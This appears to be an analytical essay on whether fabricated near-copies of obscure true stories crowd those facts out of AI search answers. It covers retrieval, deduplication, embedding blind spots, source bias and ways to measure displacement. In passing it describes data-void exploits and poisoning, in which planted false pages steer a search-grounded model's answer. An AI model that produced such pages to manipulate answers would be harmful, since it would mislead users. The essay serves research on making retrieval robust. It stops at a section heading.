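# Do plausible fabrications crowd obscure true facts out of AI search answers?

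## How AI search answers a question, and what displacement means

AI search systems answer a question by looking up web pages and having a language model write a reply from them. ChatGPT's search mode, Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity all work roughly this way. The general technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model use documents fetched for the question as well as what it learned in training. The model reads only a few pages per question, so its answer depends heavily on which pages are selected. One worry is that invented or altered versions of little-known true stories could displace the pages that tell those stories correctly.

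In an invented example, the schooner *Hester Vane* runs onto rocks outside a small fishing port on 3 November 1891. The crew gets off safely, and the town's weekly newspaper prints the only account, a short report that gives the date and names the captain, Amos Tull. A library later scans the newspaper and puts it online. Several websites then publish fluent articles about the wreck. They match the newspaper's other details, including the weather and the cargo, but they date the wreck to 1893 and name the captain as William Garrick. Someone then asks an AI search system when the *Hester Vane* sank and who was in command.

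### From the question to the answer

Without a search, the model would probably have to guess. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends strongly on how many training documents mention both the question's subject and its answer. It also found that retrieval can reduce this dependence, so search should help most with facts like Tull's command. But models do not always search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their developer interfaces. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of them, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned signs of a search in 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar, which cannot skip the search, searched in all of them.

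If the model does search, it first rewrites the question. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT sends a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn might produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For the wreck, the query might be "Hester Vane schooner wreck captain". Some research systems have the model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that the retriever may then match the generated text whether or not the documents support it. A draft that guessed 1893 would pull the search toward the wrong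 articles.

The query then goes to a retriever, which scores documents against it and returns those with the highest scores. The pool is the set of documents it could return. BM25, a standard scoring formula, scores a document on the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Few pages on the web contain both "Hester" and "Vane", so any page that names the ship scores well. Tang and colleagues consider word matching often safer for proper names, but it fails on paraphrase. If the reporter in 1891 wrote that the vessel "went ashore" and never used the word "wreck", the newspaper gets no points for that word, while a modern article called "The Wreck of the Hester Vane" does. A scanning error in the ship's name would lower the newspaper's score even more.

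A dense retriever matches by meaning instead. A neural network turns every document into a vector (a list of numbers) ahead of time, then does the same for the query and returns the documents with the closest vectors. This lets it match "went ashore" to other wordings. It is also fairly coarse, because the network processes the query and each document separately. Two articles that differ only in a year and a surname will usually get nearly identical vectors. Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings, since the two tend to fail in different cases. But neither score depends on whether Tull or Garrick commanded the ship.

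The reranker, a slower and more accurate model, then reorders the retriever's first results. Tang and colleagues describe one method in which a language model orders a small window of candidates and then moves the window along the list, and another in which it compares candidates two at a time. Such a reranker reads the query and the passage together, so it can detect that a page answers the question badly, but detecting a wrong answer is harder. The model may have learned the right date for a famous event, but for the *Hester Vane* it can check each candidate only against the others.

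Commercial systems rely on the ranking of ordinary web search. Google states in its guide for site owners that its AI features rely on its core Search ranking. In its remedies opinion in the Google antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a tool called FastSearch. FastSearch is quicker than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are worse.

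Only the highest-ranked documents, the top *k*, go on to the answering model. Apple's Eddy Cue described the process to the court with *k* at ten, saying that the model reads all of the first ten hits. Companies seldom disclose the *k* their deployed systems use. Citation counts give a rough idea of the scale. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an average of 14.7 cited sources per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. Raising *k* lets more documents through, but language models make worse use of their material as the amount of it grows.

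The system usually pastes the selected passages into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. A Microsoft witness told the court that generative AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. ChatGPT may look at the first results and send more specific queries, which could find a page the first search missed. But if the first results all name Garrick, a follow-up search for "Captain William Garrick 1893" would match the false articles even better and the newspaper hardly at all.

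The citations, which come last, are an imperfect record of how the system produced the answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, distinguish four outcomes for a page: the answer uses its content without a link, uses its content and links to it, links to it without using its content, or leaves it out entirely. An outsider cannot easily tell why a page was left out. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) found no responses in July 2026 that reliably showed which pages the system had retrieved and then left out. Perplexity's and Gemini's interfaces credited every page they returned. ChatGPT's interface showed credited pages and search results separately, and only 5 of the 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 in the visible search results. So if the newspaper is missing from the sources under an answer about the *Hester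 Vane*, the retriever may not have found it, or the model may have received it and not used it.

### Three ways to get Captain Garrick

The newspaper report is the *original*, a document that states the true fact. The articles about Garrick are *fabricated near-duplicates*, which closely resemble the original but change or invent facts. Tull's command is a *long-tail fact* because it is true, but few documents state it and few people look it up. Researchers have no agreed definition of the long tail, as the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a method for answering obscure questions, counts a question as long-tail if its subject occurs no more often than a set threshold. That is convenient for building test sets, but it measures how common the subject is, not the fact, so it can miss obscure facts about well-known subjects,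 such as the name of a famous ship's first mate.

Suppose the system passes the top five pages to the model. At first the newspaper ranks second, among general pages about the port. Then four false articles go online and score above it, so it drops to sixth place and the model never receives it. This is *rank displacement*, in which an original falls out of the top *k* because other documents have joined the pool.

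Now suppose that only three of the false articles outrank the newspaper. The newspaper comes fifth, and the model reads it alongside those three articles, which agree with one another about Garrick. If the model repeats their account despite having read the original, the result is *answer displacement*. The cause is how the model weighs conflicting pages, so a better retriever would not necessarily fix it.

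Finally, suppose the library never scanned the newspaper. The system finds only the false articles and repeats them, which is called *void filling*. The user gets the same wrong captain, but the false articles haven't displaced the original, because it wasn't available.

Deleting the false articles and asking again would distinguish these cases. After rank displacement, the newspaper would return to the top five. After answer displacement, the newspaper would already be in the top five, and the answer would change back to Tull. After void filling, the correct answer would still not appear, and the best the system could do is report that it found nothing. In another case, which only looks like displacement, the newspaper might have ranked thirtieth from the start, below every general page about the port. Someone who checked only after the false articles appeared would find them at the top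 and the newspaper missing, and could easily conclude that they had displaced it.

### Data voids

The idea that thin coverage makes a search easy to capture predates AI search. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave the name "data void" to searches for which little or no relevant material exists, or for which the existing material is "deeply problematic". Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and boyd was a researcher at Microsoft. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page held mostly automatically generated pages from weather, real estate and directory sites. Golebiewski and boyd found very few searches for it in Bing's records for February 2018, and those were likely their own.

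Both shortages matter because search engines rank pages partly by other people's searches and clicks, as well as by the pages themselves. When both are scarce, Golebiewski and boyd argued, someone could get a new page onto the first page of results "with relative ease". This was their expert judgment, which they did not test. The first page mattered most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next one. In AI search, the top *k* is a similar cutoff, except that the user cannot click past it.

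The *Hester Vane* case is much like Harrold-Oklaunion, but the definition of "data void" covers two situations that need separating here. If data is limited, an original exists and a fabrication can displace it, but if data is non-existent, a fabrication can only fill the void.

Search engines made both situations worse. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that at the time they always tried to return something and never reported having too little information. Guerra and colleagues add that a traditional results page at least shows the user an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source among them. The user doesn't get that warning from a fluent paragraph about Captain Garrick.

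### Who writes the false version, and why

Some fabrications are meant to deceive. Guerra and colleagues imagine a seller who coins the name "Ulvexa" for a hoax supplement, publishes pages about it, and then urges parents to look it up. Other fabrications are published to attract visitors and advertising income, and their publishers may not care whether a given article is accurate. Google's spam policy on "scaled content abuse" covers pages made in bulk primarily to manipulate rankings. Others are mistakes, as when a language model asked for 800 words on the *Hester Vane*, with no source to work from, may invent a plausible captain. This is a hallucination, which ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, described to the court as made-up facts "that are maybe probable to be true but not actually true".

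A retriever can't directly detect why a page was written, but the motive affects what ends up in the pool. A deceiver can write pages for one question and make them all agree, whereas independent honest mistakes should differ. Four careless articles would name four different captains unless they copied from each other. Nobody gains much by lying about Amos Tull, so for most obscure history, false pages written for traffic or by mistake seem more likely than deliberate deception. Research on *poisoning*, the deliberate planting of false documents to produce a chosen wrong answer, therefore tests AI search against a more determined opponent than it is likely to face on a question about the *Hester Vane*.

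AI-written text need not be false, either. If an article retells the newspaper report with the right date and captain, it can push the newspaper out of the top five and the user still learns about Tull. But the user no longer sees the 1891 report, and so loses the chance to check the claim against it. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, produced this effect in a simulation. A small GPT-5 model combined real web pages into search-optimized articles, and once these made up two thirds of the pool, they held about 80% of the top ten places. Answer accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71%. A figure like that 80% shows that pages were displaced, but it can't by itself show whether facts disappeared from the answers.

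### What a direct test would need

A direct test of whether plausible fabrications crowd out obscure facts would need an obscure fact, a surviving original source that already ranks in the top *k*, and at least one close false version. It would also need measurements of the ranking and the answer before and after the false version joins the pool. For the *Hester Vane*, the experimenter would ask the question repeatedly, record where the newspaper ranks and which captain the answer names, add the Garrick articles, and ask again. A good control would add the same number of *accurate* retellings instead, to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of falsehood.

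*MIRAGE* (2026) studies long answers written from polluted evidence. It uses GPT-4o-mini to make minimal edits to retrieved passages, so that each stays fluent and on topic but contains at least one checkable error. It then compares clean, mixed and fully polluted evidence of the same size. The comparison can show answer displacement but not rank displacement, because the experimenters choose what the answering model reads and the false passages never have to outrank the true ones.

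Tests on the live web use a real search ranking, but experimenters cannot see most of it, and publishing false history about real events would mislead people. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) avoided that harm by posting about fictitious entities, including a snack shop, so there were no true accounts for the posts to displace.

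## What ranking arithmetic predicts, and how to measure it

Fabrications can push an original out of the top *k* simply because there are many of them, even if the ranker doesn't prefer them. How often this should happen can be calculated by counting, and experiments can use that rate as a baseline. Only displacement above the baseline needs another explanation, such as writing style or deliberate optimization.

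### Crowding without bias

Suppose the pool holds *m* originals and *n* fabrications, and every ordering of them is equally likely. The top *k* is then a random draw of *k* pages. If C(*a*, *b*) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, there are C(*n* + *m*, *k*) possible draws, and C(*n*, *k*) of them contain nothing but fabrications. The chance that no original reaches the top *k* is therefore

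C(*n*, *k*) / C(*n* + *m*, *k*).

With a single original, this simplifies to 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1) when there are at least *k* − 1 fabrications, because the original is equally likely to land in any of *n* + 1 places and only *k* of those are high enough. For a model that reads five pages, the chances are as follows.

| Fabrications in the pool | One original | Three originals | Ten originals |
|---|---|---|---|
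| 5 | 17% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 76% | 46% | 11% |
| 50 | 90% | 74% | 39% |

Obscure facts are therefore at a disadvantage even with a neutral ranker. Twenty false articles give the *Hester Vane*'s one newspaper report a 76% chance of being left out of the pages read. For a wreck with ten original reports, it would take about 180 false articles to create the same chance that all ten are left out. Raising *k*, the number of pages read, to ten lowers the newspaper report's risk to 52%.

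The formula assumes a random shuffle in which each fabrication competes separately. Real rankers give similar pages similar scores, so similar fabrications tend to rank together, either above the original or below it. In the extreme case, all the fabrications get the same score, and the newspaper is equally likely to rank above or below them. Its risk of being crowded out is then 50% whether there are five false articles or fifty. That is much higher than the table's figure for a handful of near-copies, but lower than its figure for a large number of them.

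If a retriever ranks AI-written text above human text with the same meaning, or if someone has written the false articles to match likely questions, the risk is higher than the formula's figure. Links from other websites to the library's scan could lower it. The formula also leaves out every other page in the pool, though a general history of the port that outranks the newspaper takes up a place just as a fabrication does.

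### The same problem with scores

Once pages have scores, whether the model reads the original depends on how many fabrications score above it. Suppose the model reads five pages and the ranker gives five Garrick articles scores of 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74.

If the newspaper scores 0.80, it stays first, but false articles fill the other four of the five slots. A model that went by majority would name Garrick, while one that weighted each page by the reliability of its source might still name Tull.

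If the newspaper scores 0.73, it ranks sixth and the model never receives it. The 0.07 difference between the two cases could come from something as small as the reporter writing "went ashore" instead of "wreck". Adding more articles that score 0.72 would not change the result in either case.

### Near-duplicate detection

Search engines don't usually show several copies of the same page. That might solve this problem, depending on which pages the software groups together and which page it keeps.

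The classic method is shingling. The textbook chapter *Near-duplicates and shingling* (2009) defines a page's shingles as all its runs of consecutive words of a fixed length, typically four. To compare two pages, the software divides the number of shingles they share by the number that appear in either one. If this fraction, the Jaccard overlap, exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, the search engine indexes only one of the pages.

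A 300-word account of the wreck might have 297 different shingles. Changing the year alters the four shingles that contain it, and replacing "Amos Tull" with "William Garrick" alters five more. The true and false versions then share 288 shingles out of 306, an overlap of 0.94, so the software removes one of them. If the captain's surname appears twice more in the text, the overlap drops to 0.89 and the software keeps both. The textbook also suggests that the software may leave whole numbers out of the calculation, since they are common and are weak evidence of duplication. Changing 1891 to 1893 would then have no effect on the overlap.

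Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take too long, so search engines use a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns each shingle a random number and keeps the smallest number for each page. Two pages keep the same number only if the smallest one across both pages belongs to a shingle they share, and the probability of that equals their Jaccard overlap. After 200 rounds with different random numbers, the fraction of matches is a good estimate of the overlap. The software then chains matching pages into groups. If the newspaper matches one article and that article matches another, all three end up in the same group, even if the newspaper and the last article are less alike than the threshold requires.

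SimHash compresses a page further, into a fingerprint of 64 ones and zeros. Each word or phrase on the page has its own 64-bit code and a weight. At each of the 64 positions, the software adds the weight if the code has a one there and subtracts it if the code has a zero. The signs of the 64 totals form the fingerprint. Replacing one word among hundreds changes the totals only slightly, so few of them change sign. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma tested the method on 8 billion web pages in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (2007), counting two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. About three quarters of the pairs this flagged were real near-duplicates, and it caught about three quarters of those in the sample. When they checked pairs by hand, they counted pages that differed only in details such as advertisements or timestamps as duplicates. Ignoring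 a timestamp is sensible, but a rule that ignores small differences will also ignore a small change to the date of a shipwreck.

These methods only find the group, and the search engine still has to choose a page to represent it. In the design that Manku and colleagues describe, the crawler ignores a new page that matches one it already has, so it keeps the one it found first. The newspaper would be kept if the library scanned it before the false articles appeared. According to Google's *What is canonicalization*, Google instead groups pages whose main content is very similar and picks the one that is "objectively the most complete and useful for search users". The factors it lists include a secure connection, redirects and whether the site's own map of its pages includes the address. Search Engine Journal's *How Google Chooses Canonical Page* reports that Google's Gary Illyes described at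 least twenty weighted signals. No factor on Google's list concerns accuracy. This hardly matters for Google's examples, which are mostly duplicates within one site, such as mobile and desktop versions, but it would matter a good deal for the *Hester Vane*.

The simplest rule keeps only the top-scoring copy in each group. If all six pages above land in one group and the newspaper scores 0.80, the rule removes all five fabrications and frees four slots for other pages. If the newspaper scores 0.73, the rule keeps the Garrick article, which scores 0.78, and removes the newspaper. That is worse than doing nothing, because without the rule the newspaper would rank sixth, and a larger *k* could still include it.

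But a genuine report from 1891 may not land in the group, because modern articles would share few four-word runs with it unless they copied it. If the false articles are copies of one another, the software would merge them into one, and the newspaper would rank first or second in both cases. If a language model has reworded each false article separately, shingling would probably merge nothing, and all five would keep their places. Deduplication endangers the original when a fabrication is a light edit of it and ranks higher.

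### Why a changed date barely registers

Another way to find near-duplicates is to compare the vectors that dense retrieval uses to represent pages, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Comparing meanings should catch rewordings that shingling misses. But a vector has to represent the whole page, and a date is such a small part of it that changing the date may barely change the vector.

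Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested whether an embedding model rates a passage as more similar to a faithful rewrite or to a near-copy with one fact changed. A language model wrote both versions for each of 8,327 test passages from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. In one physics abstract, it changed a magnesium surface to beryllium. An embedding model with 80 million parameters gave the altered copies an average similarity of 0.992 to the source, against 0.827 for the faithful rewrites, and scored the altered copy higher in 99.58% of cases. Some of that gap is due to length, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the sources. The gap was smaller for the rewrites that added the least length, but the altered copies still scored much higher on average. Training the model to prefer the faithful rewrite increased how often it did so from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

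This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may do better, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar example. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the vector less than inserting two words that add little meaning.

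Both of those tests compare one text with another, as deduplication does, whereas a retriever compares a text with a question. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on financial questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models ranked the correct one higher 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. Years are also four-digit numbers, but the test excluded dates, so it is only suggestive evidence about 1891 and 1893.

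Even a retriever that handled numbers perfectly couldn't solve the *Hester Vane* problem. Someone who asks when the ship sank doesn't put the year in the question, so both dates match the question equally well. Better number handling would help a user who already knew the date and searched for "Hester Vane 1891".

### Diversity-based reranking

Some systems keep near-duplicates in the index but avoid filling the top *k* with them. Zhang explains in the lecture slides *Near-Duplicates and Shingling* that even a highly relevant page adds nothing if the reader has just seen a near-copy of it. A diversity-based reranker picks the best page first, then lowers the score of each remaining page based on its similarity to those already chosen.

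One common version multiplies a page's relevance by a weight, say 0.7, and subtracts 0.3 times its similarity to the closest page already chosen. When the newspaper scores 0.73, the reranker first picks the Garrick article at 0.78. Suppose the false articles have a similarity of 0.99 to one another and 0.83 to the newspaper, which is worded differently. The next Garrick article then gets 0.7 × 0.77 − 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.242, and the newspaper gets 0.7 × 0.73 − 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.262, which moves it from sixth place to second. If the false articles are light edits of the newspaper, it gets the same penalty as they do and stays last of the six.

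The reranker moves a page up when it differs from the other results, whether or not it is true. If nine accurate retellings dominated the results and a single invented account was worded differently, the same arithmetic would raise the invented account's rank.

Near-copies also waste space, even when they are true. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, between one and five documents about fictional events that the models could not have known from training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of 1,900 questions correctly from one document. It scored 72.1% with five copies of that document and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different kinds (news, social media, corporate, encyclopedia and blog), each supporting the right answer, it scored 87.8%.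 None of the documents contradicted each other, so the experiment can't show how a model would choose between Tull and Garrick. But it suggests that models answer less accurately when retellings of one page fill the top five than when independent accounts do.

### Measures of displacement

No single number captures all this. The most direct measure is *retention*: among questions whose original was in the top *k* before the fabrications joined the pool, the fraction whose original is still there afterwards. Retention leaves out originals that started outside the top *k* because they had no place to lose. The original's *change of rank* adds detail. If *k* is 5, a newspaper that falls from first place to fifth counts as retained, but one more fabrication ranked above it would push it out. For a set of questions, the median change is safer than the mean, which a few very long falls can distort.

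Three more measures track the added pages instead. *Pool share* is their fraction of all the documents the system could retrieve, *exposure share* is their fraction of the top *k*, and *citation share* is their fraction of the documents the answer cites. Yu and colleagues used the same three measures and called them contamination rates. The measures are most informative when compared with each other. If every ordering were equally likely, exposure share would on average equal pool share, so a consistently higher exposure share suggests that the ranker favors the added pages. Similarly, a citation share above the exposure share suggests that the answering model favors them. This last comparison doesn't work for interfaces that cite every page they return, as Perplexity's did in July 2026.

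In the two score cases, counting only the six pages about the wreck, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | Newspaper scores 0.80 | Newspaper scores 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Original retained in the top five | Yes | No |
| Change of rank | None | First to sixth |
| Pool share of the false articles | 83% | 83% |
| Exposure share of the false articles | 80% | 100% |

The exposure share here is 80%, which is slightly below what chance would give, and the original still ranks first. High exposure doesn't prove displacement, because the fabrications may have replaced pages that had nothing to do with the wreck.

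The measure that matters to users is the fraction of previously correct answers that turn wrong. Overall accuracy can hide these errors, because it stays the same if ten answers in a hundred turn wrong and ten others turn right. Splitting the newly wrong answers by retention helps distinguish rank displacement from answer displacement.

Some answers will change even without fabrications, because language models choose their words partly at random. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers when asked ten times, with the same references, who the best Twitch streamers were. The study therefore included a control in which no new documents were added. A test of displacement needs the same control to subtract the right answers that would have turned wrong without any fabrications.

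### The true-rewrite control

Even with all of these measures, a before-and-after test can't separate the effect of crowding from that of falsehood, since twenty accurate articles might have pushed the newspaper out just as well as twenty false ones. The experimenter therefore repeats the test from the same starting pool with an equal number of true rewrites that resemble the original just as closely. The true rewrites' effect on the newspaper's rank is due to crowding, and any difference between the two runs is due to falsehood.

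Suppose the original drops out for 40 questions in 100 after the true rewrites and for 42 after the fabrications. Falsehood would then have made almost no difference to the ranking, and a filter for AI-written or repetitive pages would help the newspaper's ranking about as much as a fact-checker would. The answers could still differ greatly, since the true rewrites name Tull.

The "just as closely" condition is hard to meet with the obvious methods, which are to change a fact in a copy of the original for the fabrication and to reword the original for the true rewrite. In Adeola's test, those methods produced average similarities of 0.992 and 0.827, so the fabrications would start with a large advantage unrelated to being false. A better method would be to reword the original first, keep that version as the true rewrite, and then change the date and captain in a copy of it to make the fabrication.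 The two would match in style and length and differ only in the facts.

The two sets of AI-written pages that Yu and colleagues added to their pools come closest to this control, but they differ in more than accuracy. The search-optimized articles drew on the original web pages and their distinctive keywords. The model wrote the misleading pages without the originals, and a second step replaced facts with plausible errors. Neither set was purely true or false. A larger model judged 67% of the search-optimized articles correct, compared with 38% of the misleading pages and 52% of the original web pages. If the search-optimized articles rank higher, the reason could be their keywords, sources or accuracy, and the design can't separate these.

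### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

All of this concerns one question and one pool. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) modeled a slower process, in which rare knowledge fades because people stop looking for it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) applied the idea to AI search summaries and chatbots.

Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Each of 25 simulated people can do nothing, learn traditionally by drawing a sample from the whole curve, or pay less for an AI-generated sample from a version with the tails cut off. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample moves this curve closer to the truth, and they use the results of earlier rounds to estimate which kind of learning will earn more. Neglected tails become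 more valuable, so in principle people have a reason to go back to them.

Whether they do so in time depends largely on the price of AI samples. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves with no overlap. In the default version, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as traditional ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. That version cuts off the tails 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is severe. Every ten rounds, it also brings in a new generation that takes existing public knowledge to be all there is. With the cut at two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Without new generations, the tails still thinned, but the loss didn't keep growing. The damage was also smaller when people learned faster from earlier rounds.

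These figures come from the settings of a simulation, and Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. Some evidence supports the assumption that AI output leans toward the middle. Peterson asked GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, in several wordings, what philosophers think human well-being depends on. The answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. Prompts that asked for thinkers from particular regions produced much more variety, so the models had information that their answers to the general question left out.

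The model leaves out most of what matters for the *Hester Vane*. It has no false statements, since an AI sample is a true but ordinary piece of knowledge, and it has no documents that compete for a place in a ranking. It does suggest why nobody might notice the loss. If an easy answer satisfies everyone, fewer people will open the 1891 newspaper, even while it is still online. But the model assumes that AI makes only common knowledge easier to find. A search system that finds the library's scan in seconds does the same for a rare fact, and Peterson's simulated people never have that option.

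## Ranking tests on paired human and AI-written texts

The counting baseline assumes that the ranker has no preference between an original and its imitations. Researchers have tested this by having a language model rewrite human-written passages, then checking which version a retriever ranks higher. They call a tendency to favor the AI version *source bias*. Most of these rewrites are meant to keep the original's meaning, so the tests measure how AI wording affects ranking, but one 2026 test changes the facts instead.

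### The paired design

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used two collections of human-written text. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 claims to check against them. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions from Google users. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite every passage without seeing the questions, so it couldn't tailor the text to them, and put both versions into one pool. ChatGPT also rewrote the SciFact abstracts.

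The AI rewrites had no obvious advantage when searched separately from the human texts. The retriever Contriever put a relevant abstract first for 54.0% of SciFact claims when the pool held only human text and 55.7% when it held only AI text. Human readers compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing who had written what, and judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% and 98% of cases. The vectors of the two versions usually had a similarity above 0.95, but this is weak evidence that the facts survived. In Adeola's test, the embedding model almost always gave a copy with one altered fact a higher similarity to the source than it gave a faithful rewrite. None of these checks compared the versions fact by fact, so some of the "true" rewrites may contain errors.

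To measure bias, Dai and colleagues scored each mixed ranking twice, once counting only the human versions as correct and once counting only the AI versions. The first-place score is the percentage of questions for which a relevant passage of that kind ranked first. The relative difference is the human score minus the AI score, divided by their average. It ranges from −200% to +200%, and negative values mean that the retriever favors AI text. With both versions of SciFact in the pool, Contriever scored 24.0 for human text and 31.0 for AI text, so the relative difference is −7 divided by 27.5, or −25.5%.

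### What Dai and colleagues found

These are the relative differences for first place with the Llama 2 rewrites. TF-IDF is an older word-matching formula, and the last four retrievers are neural.

| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | +25.6% | +70.5% |
| BM25 | +23.9% | +16.5% |
| ANCE | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| BERM | −37.0% | −51.8% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever | −25.5% | −22.6% |

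With ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact, the neural retrievers scored between −22.1% and −32.8%, and BM25 scored zero. Rerankers showed a stronger effect. When the reranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, it put a Llama 2 rewrite first for 39.7% of claims and a human abstract first for 19.7%, even though BM25's own ranking had favored the human abstracts.

The gaps were smaller when Dai and colleagues scored the top five places together, with differences between −5.5% and −14.2% for the neural retrievers on SciFact. A rewrite that ranks just above its source can take first place from it, but the source is usually still among the five pages that the model reads. With only one rewrite per original, source bias should therefore cause little rank displacement. The bias matters more when there are many rewrites, because each has a slightly better than even chance of ranking above the original.

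### Why word matching behaves differently

BM25 has no training from which it could learn to rank human-written text higher. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, traced its apparent bias toward human text to the questions, which people had also written.

A formula called query likelihood shows the reason most simply. It treats a document as a bag of words and scores it by the logarithm of the probability of drawing the question's words from that bag. Averaged over many questions and documents, this score is at most a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the words in the questions and the words in the documents. The divergence is zero when the two use every word equally often and grows as their vocabularies differ more, so documents score better on average when their vocabulary resembles that of the questions.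 Language models tend to write "significant" where people write "important", and "typically" where people write "mostly", so their documents match people's questions a little less well.

If this is right, human documents should have less of an advantage when a language model words the questions. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions for eight collections, whose documents Llama 3 8B had rewritten. They measured preference over the top 200 results on a scale from −1 (all AI) to 1 (all human). With people's questions, BM25 favored human documents in all eight collections, by 0.042 to 0.366. With GPT-4's questions, that preference shrank in every collection, and in three it became a slight preference for AI documents. Across four word-matching formulas, the correlation between the gap in divergence and the preference was 0.93 to 0.96.

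This makes BM25 a weaker protection for human originals in AI search, where a model usually writes the query. The protection may be weaker still for the *Hester Vane*, because a modern article probably shares more vocabulary with a modern query than an 1891 newspaper does. The study didn't test text that old.

Huang and colleagues also criticized the relative difference itself, because it mixes a retriever's preference for a source with its success at finding relevant text. They give an example in which human documents take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but nobody has judged whether those two are relevant. The usual relevance score is then 0.93 for AI text and 0.68 for human text, so the retriever appears to favor AI text. Their alternative ignores relevance and counts how many of the top documents came from each source, giving more weight to higher places.

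### The perplexity account

The first detailed explanation of the neural retrievers' preference for AI text was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text usually has low perplexity because models tend to choose likely words. Most neural retrievers start out as language models, so predictability might affect their relevance scores.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text (lower perplexity), which ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. They also argued mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, the changes to a passage's vector that make its words easier to predict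 also raise its relevance score, so a retriever that models language better should rank better and be more biased.

A two-stage regression estimates the effect of perplexity on relevance scores. The first stage predicts each passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts its relevance score from the predicted perplexity. Across six retrievers and three collections, 10 of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was both.

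But the regression can't show that perplexity causes the difference in relevance scores. It relies entirely on whether a human or an AI wrote the passage, so its estimate is the gap in relevance scores between AI and human text divided by the gap in perplexity. If a retriever favored AI text for another reason, such as its vocabulary, the result would still look like an effect of perplexity.

Wang and colleagues used the estimate to correct rankings without retraining the retriever. They multiplied each passage's perplexity by the estimated effect and subtracted the result from its score. Since the effect is usually negative, this raises the scores of less predictable texts. In a collection of COVID-19 research, the correction moved ANCE's relative difference over the top three places from −33.6% to −1.9%, and TAS-B's from −73.4% to −37.4%. In a web search collection, it overcorrected ANCE,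 from −21.0% to +35.0%. Most retrievers lost less than two points of accuracy, though one based on BERT, an early language model, lost almost eight on the COVID-19 collection. The correction would probably raise the score of the *Hester Vane*'s newspaper report, whose old-fashioned phrasing and scanning errors are hard to predict, but it would also raise the score of gibberish for the same reason.

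### Retrievers before and after fine-tuning

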